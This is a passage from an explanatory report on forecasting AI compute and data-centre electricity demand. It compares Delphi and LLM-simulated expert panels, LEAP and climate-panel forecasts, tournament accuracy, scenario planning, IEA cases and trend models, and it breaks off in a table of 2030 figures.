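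Exchanging reasons is the best-supported remedy. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some people only the group's averages, some only other people's reasons, and some no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The others made larger changes that did not generally improve their accuracy. Dalkey had tested the exchange of reasons in the 1960s and found no benefit, but his subjects were students guessing at almanac facts, who probably had few good reasons to offer.

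A narrow final range in a Delphi forecast is weak evidence of accuracy, so a sceptical reader should look for the first-round spread and for what changed the experts' minds. If the experts gave full distributions in the first round, a cautious facilitator can take the central estimate from the last round and use the first round to judge how wide the range should be.

### The policy Delphi

Some studies do not seek agreement. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi for questions with no single correct answer, such as whether a government should build its own computing centres. The organiser recruits people with opposing views and asks them to rate how desirable, feasible and important each option is. The result is a summary of the arguments and the assumptions behind them.

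*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi study of European AI policy run in 2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 answered at least one of the two rounds. The second round asked about specific policies that had come up in the first, rather than asking participants to revise their earlier answers, and it admitted new participants to widen the range of views. The clearest finding was a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. They rated greater citizen participation as desirable but unlikely.

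A forecasting Delphi that asked only for probabilities would have missed the gap between what experts expected and what they thought should happen, and one that asked loosely about "the future of AI policy" might have mixed the two judgements together. The same can happen with compute, where someone who thinks a country ought to have 6 GW may give 6 GW when asked what it will have. Asking the two questions separately takes little extra effort.

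The panel also shows how hard it is to recruit company insiders. Two of the 22 respondents in the first round came from industry, and one of 19 in the second. A compute panel with those proportions would have very little access to unpublished building plans.

### Panels simulated by language models

Since 2025 several groups have replaced some or all of the experts with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. This is appealing because human panels are slow and expensive and lose members between rounds, while a model can simulate the answers of fifty experts in an afternoon.

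Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built a panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate probabilities for claims about the safety of AI systems. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory analyst. Each copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers and answered again. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds.

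The panel of model copies answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions dated from after the model's training data ended, so it could not have learned the outcomes. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans sometimes had more than six months of extra news. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions they got wrong, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

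The panel's probabilities were also less extreme than the humans', which can improve calibration without making a forecast more useful. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. The weighting is also questionable. Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less from round to round, so a copy that repeats a bad number gains influence. Cooke's method would have weighted the copies by accuracy instead.

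Unlike fifty people, fifty copies of one model share the same training, and so probably many of the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. This matters to every averaging rule above. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, that combining forecasts helps most when their errors are not highly correlated. A panel built from several companies' models would be somewhat more varied. Newer models are far stronger than GPT-4o-mini and should forecast better, but that alone would not make their copies more independent of one another.

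In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to a panel of six senior experts, where it gathered evidence and answered as another respondent. In a preliminary test, the model reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents on medical and health topics. It was instructed to use only public sources from before each study, but some of the agreement may still come from what it had learned in training. Agreement with experts also shows accuracy only if the experts were right. In an exercise on strength training with 159 items, the model disagreed with the panel on four, all of which depended on practical judgement about particular circumstances.

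*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) went furthest in replacing human experts. It used a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate five specialists debating Germany's energy transition to 2050, with instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly. The model chose 15 factors with three possible states each and judged how every state of one factor would affect every state of the others. This took 1,890 judgements, more than most human panels would complete. The transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words, let a reader trace how the simulated panel reached any particular score.

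That record is more complete than most human panels leave behind, but the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. The forecasts run to 2050, and nobody can score them yet. A simulated panel can still be useful before the real one meets. A facilitator can give the questionnaire to fifty copies of the model overnight, find the items they interpret differently, and rewrite those before taking up any expert's time.

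## What have expert panels forecast about AI compute, and how accurate were they?

No published Delphi study appears to have asked experts directly how large an AI compute shortfall will be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers have used Delphi for other questions about AI. A shortfall is harder to ask about because the question has to specify a date, a place and a price.

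Planners therefore have to rely on panels that forecast related quantities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has forecast global data-centre capacity and AI's share of US electricity. A much smaller panel, recruited for a study of climate change, has forecast AI's worldwide electricity use. Nobody can check their 2030 forecasts yet, but a 2022 forecasting tournament asked questions about AI whose answers are now known.

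### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, 119 of them work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. Twenty work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel has no separate group for people who build data centres or run power grids. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

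LEAP panellists receive background information, past data and the rule for deciding the answer to each question. Unlike Delphi panellists, they do not see the group's estimates and revise their own in a second round, but the institute repeats some questions months later. In the first three surveys, which had six questions each, experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey, or about seven minutes a question. Sackman calculated an average of 19 seconds a question for the Bell Canada study.

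For most numerical questions, panellists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and the institute scores each one against the true value. If an expert's 75% quantile for capacity is 120 GW, the penalty is 0.75 × 20 = 15 when the true figure is 140 GW and 0.25 × 20 = 5 when it is 100 GW. Raising the quantile by 1 GW would cut the penalty by 0.75 if the truth were higher than 120 GW and add 0.25 if it were lower. These effects balance on average for an expert who sees a 25% chance of a higher figure, so an honest answer gives the best expected score. The institute pays prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons.

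### LEAP's forecast of data-centre capacity

In its fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the total installed capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2030. It defined these as sites of 100 MW, following the International Energy Agency (IEA), which estimated their total capacity in 2024 at 36 GW. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives these medians for 2030.

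| Group | Median for the end of 2030 | Multiple of 2024 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 92 GW | 2.6 | 17% |
| Superforecasters | 86 GW | 2.4 | 16% |
| Public | 83 GW | 2.3 | 15% |

Experts and superforecasters did not differ by more than chance would explain. The public also came within 10% of the experts, which is more surprising on such a technical question. All three groups probably used the same starting point, since their medians are close to 85 GW, the middle of the IEA's projection of 62 to 108 GW. In McGregor's 1936 experiment, people who saw past membership figures for the Communist Party also gave tightly grouped predictions, whether or not the figures were right.

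The panellists' written reasons differed more than their numerical forecasts. Some thought the data-centre boom was a bubble, while others expected AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to bring in far more revenue without more staff.

Growth of 17% a year looks modest beside the recent growth of AI data centres. Energy Central, reporting the IEA's data, puts the growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 17% overall and 50% for centres that focus on AI. LEAP's experts would be about right if the largest sites grew no faster than the overall rate, but those sites should grow faster because AI is the main reason for building them. The 2030 total is very sensitive to the growth rate, and would be 137 GW at 25% a year and 174 GW at 30%.

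Unlike LEAP, market analysts count hyperscale capacity by owner. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Capacity to Triple by 2030, Driven by Generative AI* counts the data centres of 19 large cloud and internet companies. By that measure, the number of sites had doubled in five years, growth of about 15% a year, and new sites were getting bigger. BloombergNEF's *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook* uses "hyperscaler" only for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon. Its definition excludes a giant campus built by a newcomer, which LEAP would include.

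*Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast* projects 118 GW of data centres in the United States alone in 2030, 52% more than BloombergNEF forecast in December 2025, the month LEAP's survey closed. The 118 GW covers sites of all sizes, while LEAP's median of 92 GW covers only large sites worldwide, so both can be right only if a large share of American capacity is in sites below 100 MW. BloombergNEF attributes much of the growth to gigawatt-scale campuses, so LEAP's median now looks low.

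### LEAP's forecast of AI's electricity use

An earlier LEAP survey asked what share of US electricity would be used to train and run AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts responded between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Nobody publishes official figures for this share, so the institute estimated it at 1% for 2024. Murphy and colleagues report the forecasts below.

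| Year | Experts' median | Middle half of the experts' best estimates | Typical expert's own 25% and 75% quantiles | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 3% to 6.4% | 2% and 7% | 3% |
| 2030 | 7% | 5% to 10% | 4.5% and 12% | 6% |
| 2040 | 12% | 8% to 19.7% | 6% and 20% | 10% |

The medians imply that AI's share grows by about 59% a year until 2027, 20% a year from 2027 to 2030, and under 6% a year in the 2030s. So the experts expected rapid growth to continue for about two years and then slow sharply. A planner who uses the 7% figure is relying on that slowdown, and if it came one or two years late, 2030 demand would be much higher.

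The experts said a slowdown could come from shortages of chips, permits, transmission lines and cooling water, from more efficient models, or from investors tiring of losing money. Some pointed out that electric cars will increase total electricity use, so AI's share could level off while its consumption kept rising. Experts with high forecasts cited the money companies had already committed and competition with China, and doubted that efficiency would reduce consumption.

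Many panellists started from published projections, and the survey form listed several, including one from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that AI could use around 10% of US electricity by 2030. The experts' median is therefore partly a weighted summary of reports that a planner could read directly. The panel adds its judgement of which reports to believe and how wrong they might be.

The institute also combines the experts' answers into one distribution by averaging probabilities. For 2040, the middle half of this distribution runs from about 6% to 24%. Individual experts' uncertainty accounts for 54% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for 46%. But the institute doesn't ask experts for quantiles below 25% or above 75%, and fits a smooth curve to estimate the rest. Someone sizing a power line for a level of demand with a 5% chance of being exceeded would be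 relying mostly on the shape of that curve.

### The climate panel's forecast

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a preprint, fed expert judgement into a model of the world's energy system. Its researchers recruited 17 people for interviews, workshops and surveys, and 12 took part in the surveys. Of those 12, seven were wholly or partly academics, and three worked in technology or elsewhere in the private sector.

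The interviews asked people to describe the best and worst extremes for AI and the climate in 2050. Ten of the 12 survey respondents had been interviewed first, which fits Rowe and Wright's advice to start with the extremes. The respondents gave wide ranges.

| Estimate for 2030 | Low (20%) | Median | High (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use | 530 TWh | 1,395 TWh | 2,309 TWh |
| As a share of the world's electricity in 2024 | 1.7% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
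| Average IT load with a PUE of 1.1 | 55 GW | 145 GW | 240 GW |
| Average IT load with a PUE of 1.3 | 47 GW | 122 GW | 203 GW |
| Average IT load with a PUE of 1.6 | 38 GW | 99.5 GW | 165 GW |

The researchers' IT load figures are annual averages, so installed capacity would have to be larger. With a PUE of 1.3 and the 70% utilisation assumed earlier, the median of 122 GW would need about 175 GW of installed IT capacity. The panel's range for 2040 is 995 to 8,311 TWh, more than a factor of eight.

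The climate panel's median for 2030 is high compared with other projections. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that the IEA's latest projection for all data centres in 2030, including those not used for AI, is 950 TWh. The panel's median for AI alone is 47% higher. The unit, a share of the world's electricity in 2024, may have contributed to this. The IEA's projection is about 3% in that unit, and an expert who answers 4.5% instead may not feel that the difference is large, though it amounts to 445 TWh a year.

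### How far do the two panels disagree?

LEAP's 92 GW and the climate panel's 99.5 to 145 GW are forecasts of different quantities, though they seem to agree fairly well. LEAP's experts forecast the installed capacity of large sites, whether or not their computers run AI, while the climate panel forecast the average consumption of AI hardware in sites of any size. Converting the forecasts to electricity use makes the comparison fairer. The table uses illustrative assumptions wherever the panels gave no figure.

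| Forecast for 2030 | Assumptions | Electricity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 92 GW | 92 GW is total power, 70% utilisation | 560 TWh | All computing at large sites |
| LEAP, 92 GW | 92 GW is IT load, PUE of 1.3, 70% utilisation | 730 TWh | All computing at large sites |
| LEAP, 92 GW | 92 GW is IT load, PUE of 1.6, full load all year | 1,290 TWh | All computing at large sites |
| LEAP, 7% of US electricity | US uses 4,400 TWh and has half of the world's AI consumption | 620 TWh | AI at all sites |
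| Climate panel's median | None | 1,395 TWh | AI at all sites |

LEAP's 92 GW of hyperscale capacity would use less electricity than the climate panel expects AI to use, even if every site ran only AI at full load all year with inefficient cooling. Under the middle set of assumptions, smaller sites would have to use another 660 TWh on AI to close the gap. That seems unlikely, because large AI developers favour large sites.

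LEAP's electricity forecast allows a more direct comparison, because it also covers AI alone. The climate panel's median is a little over twice as high. The two would match only if the United States accounted for 22% of the world's AI electricity use, which is implausibly low for the country where most of the largest AI companies are based. The ranges overlap, though. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave best estimates that convert to between 440 and 880 TWh worldwide, and the climate panel's low value is 530 TWh. So each panel considered the other's central estimate possible or nearly so.

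The growth rate each forecast implies gives a rough way to choose between them. If AI used 1% of US electricity in 2024, and the United States accounted for half of AI's electricity use worldwide, then the world total was about 80 TWh. Reaching LEAP's 620 TWh by 2030 would take growth of about 41% a year, and reaching the climate panel's 1,395 TWh would take 61%. The IEA's growth figure for AI-focused data centres in 2025 was 50%, and six years at that rate would give about 900 TWh. The starting figure is uncertain, but growth usually slows as an industry gets larger, which makes LEAP's forecast more plausible as a central estimate. A power company would still be unwise to treat the climate panel's forecast as an extreme case.

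A planner cannot calculate a compute shortfall by subtracting one panel's forecast from the other's. The climate panel forecast how much electricity AI will use, which depends on data centres being built, so its figure of 1,395 TWh assumes that the capacity will exist. The difference between that figure and LEAP's reflects a disagreement about how much capacity will be built, and doesn't measure how many customers will be unable to buy compute.

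### Industry opinion surveys

Industry surveys include direct questions about shortages. In one, 83% of 200 data-centre managers expected demand to exceed capacity. If the 200 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, but the vagueness of the question is a bigger problem. Managers can answer yes whether they expect a gap of 1% or 50%, and each can have a different year, region and price in mind, so nobody can later establish whether they were right.

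The 83% is the share of managers who expected a shortfall, not the probability of one, and it doesn't measure how confident they were. If every manager thought a shortfall only slightly more likely than not, all of them might answer yes, and the result would be 100%. If 83% were certain of a shortfall and the other 17% were certain there would be none, the result would be 83%.

LEAP's first survey caused similar confusion. It asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's launch report presented as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. Readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its text. In another survey, it discarded a question about AI in schools because panellists had read it in opposite ways. A quick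 poll of managers will probably have similar problems, since even a research group that specialises in wording forecasts had them.

Respondents' interests may also affect their answers. Data-centre managers benefit when customers believe that capacity is scarce, because customers then sign longer leases. Just over half of the fund managers in the November 2026 survey, by contrast, expected at least one technology giant to announce a cut in spending. Both groups could be right, because companies can cut spending while compute is short. Unlike LEAP, neither survey rewarded accuracy. Opinion surveys are still useful for finding current problems, such as long waits for transformers, because managers know about these from their own work.

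### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes them as a mix of superforecasters and specialists, who were rewarded for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The tournament asked about the largest AI training run, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no result for that question, so the tournament's results on AI progress are the closest available evidence.

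Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI system did so in July 2025.

| What AI systems achieved | Chance according to specialists | Chance according to superforecasters |
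|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the results are better evidence of one large misjudgement about the speed of AI than of four separate ones. The specialists made the same misjudgement as the superforecasters, but to a lesser degree. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000.

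The participants underestimated progress in software but overestimated progress in climate technologies that need new industrial plants. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

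AI compute depends on both software progress, which drives demand for chips, and physical construction, because supplying chips requires factories, substations and buildings. If the pattern from the tournament carried over, panels would forecast too little demand and too much capacity, and the shortage would be worse than forecast. But the pattern may not apply to capacity, because green hydrogen and carbon capture had few customers willing to pay their full cost, whereas the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. BloombergNEF's upward revision suggests that analysts have recently underestimated data-centre construction.

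Across the tournament's 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute notes that the rules had an advantage, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

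Data-centre construction is changing quickly in the late 2020s, so a straight extrapolation could be badly wrong, but it is still a useful check. When a panel's forecast for 2030 differs from the recent trend, as LEAP's slowdown in electricity use does, the panel should be able to explain why.

### Have panels improved since 2022?

LEAP's early results suggest that experts still underestimate how quickly AI improves. In the same survey as the capacity question, the institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set, though the set was small and this meant solving five of 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, but none had solved more than one.

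The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, which included a question about METR's measurements. METR measures the longest software tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, before the survey had closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, which was most of the progress the experts had forecast for the next eight months.

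In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, invited the public to predict that year's developments in AI. According to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue growth. The revenue error matters more for compute. A model can do well on a benchmark that takes an afternoon to run, but revenue grows when customers use models every day, which requires chips.

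### What this implies for forecasts of compute

Experts who underestimate AI progress may still forecast capacity correctly. LEAP's experts forecast how much data-centre capacity will be installed, which depends on what companies can build as well as what they want. If AI improved so quickly that customers would use 200 GW in 2030, but suppliers could deliver transformers and chips for only 92 GW, LEAP's capacity forecast would be exactly right despite a severe shortage.

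Demand forecasts are more exposed to errors about AI progress. The IEA reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the main model providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue, and that bottlenecks in energy supply and chip manufacturing had tightened. The spring shortage of 2026 followed the same pattern. Better models can also reduce demand for chips if developers find ways to run them more cheaply, so surprising progress could raise or lower demand.

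Forecasts can also go out of date. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's panellists raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The changes were modest, and three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. But the changes took only nine months, and the 92 GW forecast dates from the middle of that period. Planners who want to use that forecast should ask the panel again, which LEAP's design makes easy.

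LEAP's experts also forecast hyperscale capacity at the end of 2026. Once the IEA or a market analyst publishes a total for that date using the 100 MW definition, planners will have their first direct evidence of how well the panel predicts construction. If capacity is already well above the forecast after one year, the 2030 figure is probably too low, because the experts based both forecasts on the same view of how fast companies can build.

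## What can scenarios say about demand that cannot be predicted?

Panels such as LEAP ask experts how likely different amounts of capacity are. Scenario planners doubt that anyone can give good probabilities for AI demand in 2030, so they look for plans that would work tolerably well in several futures.

### Herman Kahn and Pierre Wack

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, began writing scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. No two nuclear powers had ever fought one, so he had no record to extrapolate from. Each scenario was an invented sequence of events, detailed enough to show where a leader's decision could change the outcome. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described a "standard world" that followed existing trends, along with several variations on it. Many energy reports still present a base case and departures from it.

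Pierre Wack made scenarios popular in business through his work at Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. He described this work in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. Wack looked first for events that were bound to happen. His example was the Ganges, where heavy rain in the upper basin means a flood in the cities downstream a few days later. In the oil market, demand was growing quickly, and some of the largest exporters already earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to pump more. In 1972 his team showed Shell's managers scenarios in which the exporters forced up the price of oil. The price roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974.

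According to Wack, scenario planning helped Shell adjust to slower growth in oil demand sooner than its rivals did. Most of the evidence for this comes from Shell's own planners, and there is no way to test how Shell would have done in the 1970s without scenarios.

Wack saw little value in scenarios that only put a high and a low number on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. Managers already knew that the price could go up or down, and they needed to understand what would move it.

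### How to build a set of scenarios

A scenario exercise starts with a decision and a date, such as how much grid capacity a region should reserve for data centres by 2030. A question like "How will AI develop?" is too broad to show which facts matter. The planner then lists everything that could affect the answer and sets aside whatever is already settled. For example, a power line that takes ten years to build and has not been started will not exist in 2030 in any scenario. The important factors that are still open are the critical uncertainties.

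The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) illustrates the next steps, because it explains how the office, which advises the British government, chose its scenarios. For the original 2023 set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, the extent of its use, and geopolitics. It defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team then checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

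The 2026 update has six uncertainties because the office now treats job losses separately from the extent of AI use. The office scores each one from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, so the choice of five scenarios depends on the experts' judgement. The experts voted for a varied set, so the five scenarios are not a sample of what is likely.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Use of AI and its effects |
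|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited use, little economic gain |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Wide use, security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People supervise most tasks, economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces many workers, profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Speeds up sharply | Large growth, widespread job losses, severe safety risks |

The planner then has to estimate how much compute each scenario would need. The Government Office for Science leaves this to the users of its scenarios, who are supposed to work out what each one would mean for their own field. Demand for compute would not depend only on AI progress. Progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but people use AI much more in Open Frontier, so it would need far more inference capacity. Much of that capacity might be in ordinary data centres spread around the country,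 since Open Frontier relies on models that anyone can download and run.

Once the scenarios have numbers, the planner tests each plan in each scenario and notes where the plan fails. The British scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. Finally, the planner picks signposts, which are observable events that would occur early in one scenario but not in the others.

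A planner who cares only about a compute shortfall needs just two critical uncertainties: how much compute customers want and how much suppliers can build. In this invented example, each is either 100 or 200 GW in 2030.

| | Suppliers can build 200 GW | Suppliers can build 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers want 200 GW** | Boom: supply keeps up | Shortage of 100 GW |
| **Customers want 100 GW** | Surplus of up to 100 GW | Slow growth: supply keeps up |

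Demand is the same in the boom and shortage scenarios, so a planner cannot tell from strong demand alone which of the two is coming. Delivery times for transformers and memory chips would be better indicators. The surplus is given as "up to" 100 GW because suppliers might notice weak demand and stop building.

### High, base and low runs of one model

Most compute reports use "scenario" in a simpler sense, for a rerun of one model with input values above or below the central ones. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 report on energy and AI, uses the more precise term "sensitivity cases" for these reruns.

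| Case | What the IEA changed | Data centres' electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Central assumptions | about 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster uptake of AI, supply chains that cope better | over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Faster efficiency gains, same demand for services | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower uptake, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | about 700 TWh |

The International Energy Agency's Base Case has data centres using 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. The model's main input is the number of servers that industry analysts expect manufacturers to ship, so its projections for the next few years depend on those analysts. The scenarios differ more after that, and by 2035 the highest is about 2.4 times the lowest. The agency puts its Lift-Off scenario about 45% above the Base Case in 2035, which implies about 1,200 TWh for the Base Case.

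These cases are useful to an electricity company, but they cannot show a shortfall. Lift-Off combines high demand with suppliers who can meet it, and Headwinds combines weak demand with slow construction, so the other two corners of the two-by-two table are empty. McKinsey's *Powering AI* pairs demand and supply the same way for the United States. Its accelerated scenario assumes that the industry avoids supply-chain shortages, and its constrained scenario has slower adoption because of limited supply. Neither set includes high demand combined with slow construction, the future that worries buyers of compute most. To estimate a gap, as the UK government did for Britain, a forecaster has to compare a demand scenario with a separate projection of supply.

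Some researchers attach numbers to their scenarios. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, by Fan, Wilson and colleagues, describes four scenarios that Wijnhoven and Paccou developed for AI's electricity use: limits to growth, sustainable AI, energy crunch, and abundance without boundaries. Across the four, AI's use rises from 100 TWh in 2025 to between 510 and 880 TWh in 2030, then ranges from 190 to 1,370 TWh in 2035. The 190 TWh figure is below the whole 2030 range, so AI's use falls after 2030 in at least one scenario. None of the IEA's 2025 cases includes such a fall, which would matter to a power company recovering an investment over 30 years.

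Elaborate stories can also miss the main uncertainty. Fan and colleagues projected data centres' electricity consumption to 2050 under the five storylines of global social and economic development that climate researchers use. They used two periods in the industry's history as bounds. From 2010 to 2017, efficiency gains kept consumption roughly flat although use of digital services soared, and from 2020 to 2024 demand grew faster than efficiency. Projected consumption in 2050 ranged from 1,800 to 5,000 TWh across the storylines, but the choice between the two historical patterns mattered more than the choice of storyline. A compute planner probably learns more from varying demand and efficiency than from writing detailed accounts of world politics.

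### The World Energy Outlook 2026

The IEA's main annual report, the World Energy Outlook, uses scenarios in another sense. According to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), two of the three main scenarios in the 2025 edition start from a set of policies and explore their consequences, while the third, Net Zero Emissions by 2050, works backwards from a goal. The IEA says that none of the three is a forecast.

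The world now has about 120 GW of data centres, and in its 2026 report the IEA expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The existing 120 GW already includes AI servers, and the extra capacity is part of the agency's main scenario (TRT Haber, *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*). In that scenario, data centres use 1,000 TWh in 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

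The two figures are consistent only if data centres run far below capacity. Running 240 GW at full power all year would use about 2,100 TWh, so 1,000 TWh means an average load of 48%. The 70% utilisation assumed earlier would give nearly 1,500 TWh. Operators fill new sites gradually and keep some capacity in reserve, which explains part of the difference. Converting announced gigawatts into electricity use at 70% utilisation or more will probably overestimate consumption.

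The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity reached 17 GW in September 2026, about ten times as much as two years earlier, and the agency expects around 50 GW once developers finish them. Finishing them would add about 33 of the 90 GW of new AI capacity in the scenario. The IEA has slightly raised its 2030 projection from the 950 TWh it gave months earlier, but it still expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back growth.

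### Trend models

Some forecasters extend the recent growth of AI chips and then check the result against the supply chain. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) did this for AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The computing performance of each square millimetre of chip rises about 1.35-fold a year, and the area of AI chips that factories make rises about 1.65-fold. Multiplying these rates, Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, or tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Newer chips need fewer watts for the same work, so power demand grows a little more slowly, from 15 GW in 2025 to 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027. RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) extrapolated the supply of chips and projected a similar 68 GW for 2027.

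The AI Futures Project's spreadsheet projects 435 GW of AI compute in 2030, according to the *Compute Forecast* in Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI. Dean expected a limited supply of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. The forecast adds 33 GW in 2027. If yearly additions grew 1.25-fold from there, and chips of a given size drew the same power, the total in 2030 would be about 220 GW. To reach 435 GW, yearly additions would have to grow about 1.8-fold. The forecast for 2030 therefore depends mostly on when growth slows, and past growth gives little information about that.

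Europe 2031 starts from the AI Futures Project's numbers but assumes an earlier slowdown, and expects about 370 GW by 2031. Its limiting factor is the number of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It assumes there will be about 700 by 2031, which could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. Half of that output would cover the 370 GW, but it would also cover, or nearly cover, the 435 GW, so this check rules out very little.

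The starting point is uncertain too. Europe 2031 puts AI capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, whereas Dean's trend model projected 15 GW for 2025 and 29 GW for 2026. If both counted the same thing, the model was about a year behind what happened, even though its 2030 forecast is at the high end.

Unlike the IEA's cases, Europe 2031 includes a scenario in which a government decision changes the result. In the default scenario, Europe has about 21 GW of AI compute in 2031, somewhat over 5% of the world total. In the epilogue, European governments pursue a much more ambitious policy and Europe reaches 15%, or about 56 GW. The world total stays the same because chip factories already run close to their limit, so Europe would mostly be taking chips from the United States. The comparison is useful to a European minister, who can influence Europe's share but has little power over the total.

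### The 2030 figures side by side

Bain (2025) estimates the world's total compute requirements, and Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) adds up the plans of individual companies. Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, forecast the power needed for the largest single training run.

| Source | Figure for 2030 | What it counts |
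|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, on the IEA's main scenario | about 240 GW | All data centres in the world |
| Asianet Newsable, on the same scenario | 1,000 TWh | All data centres in the world |
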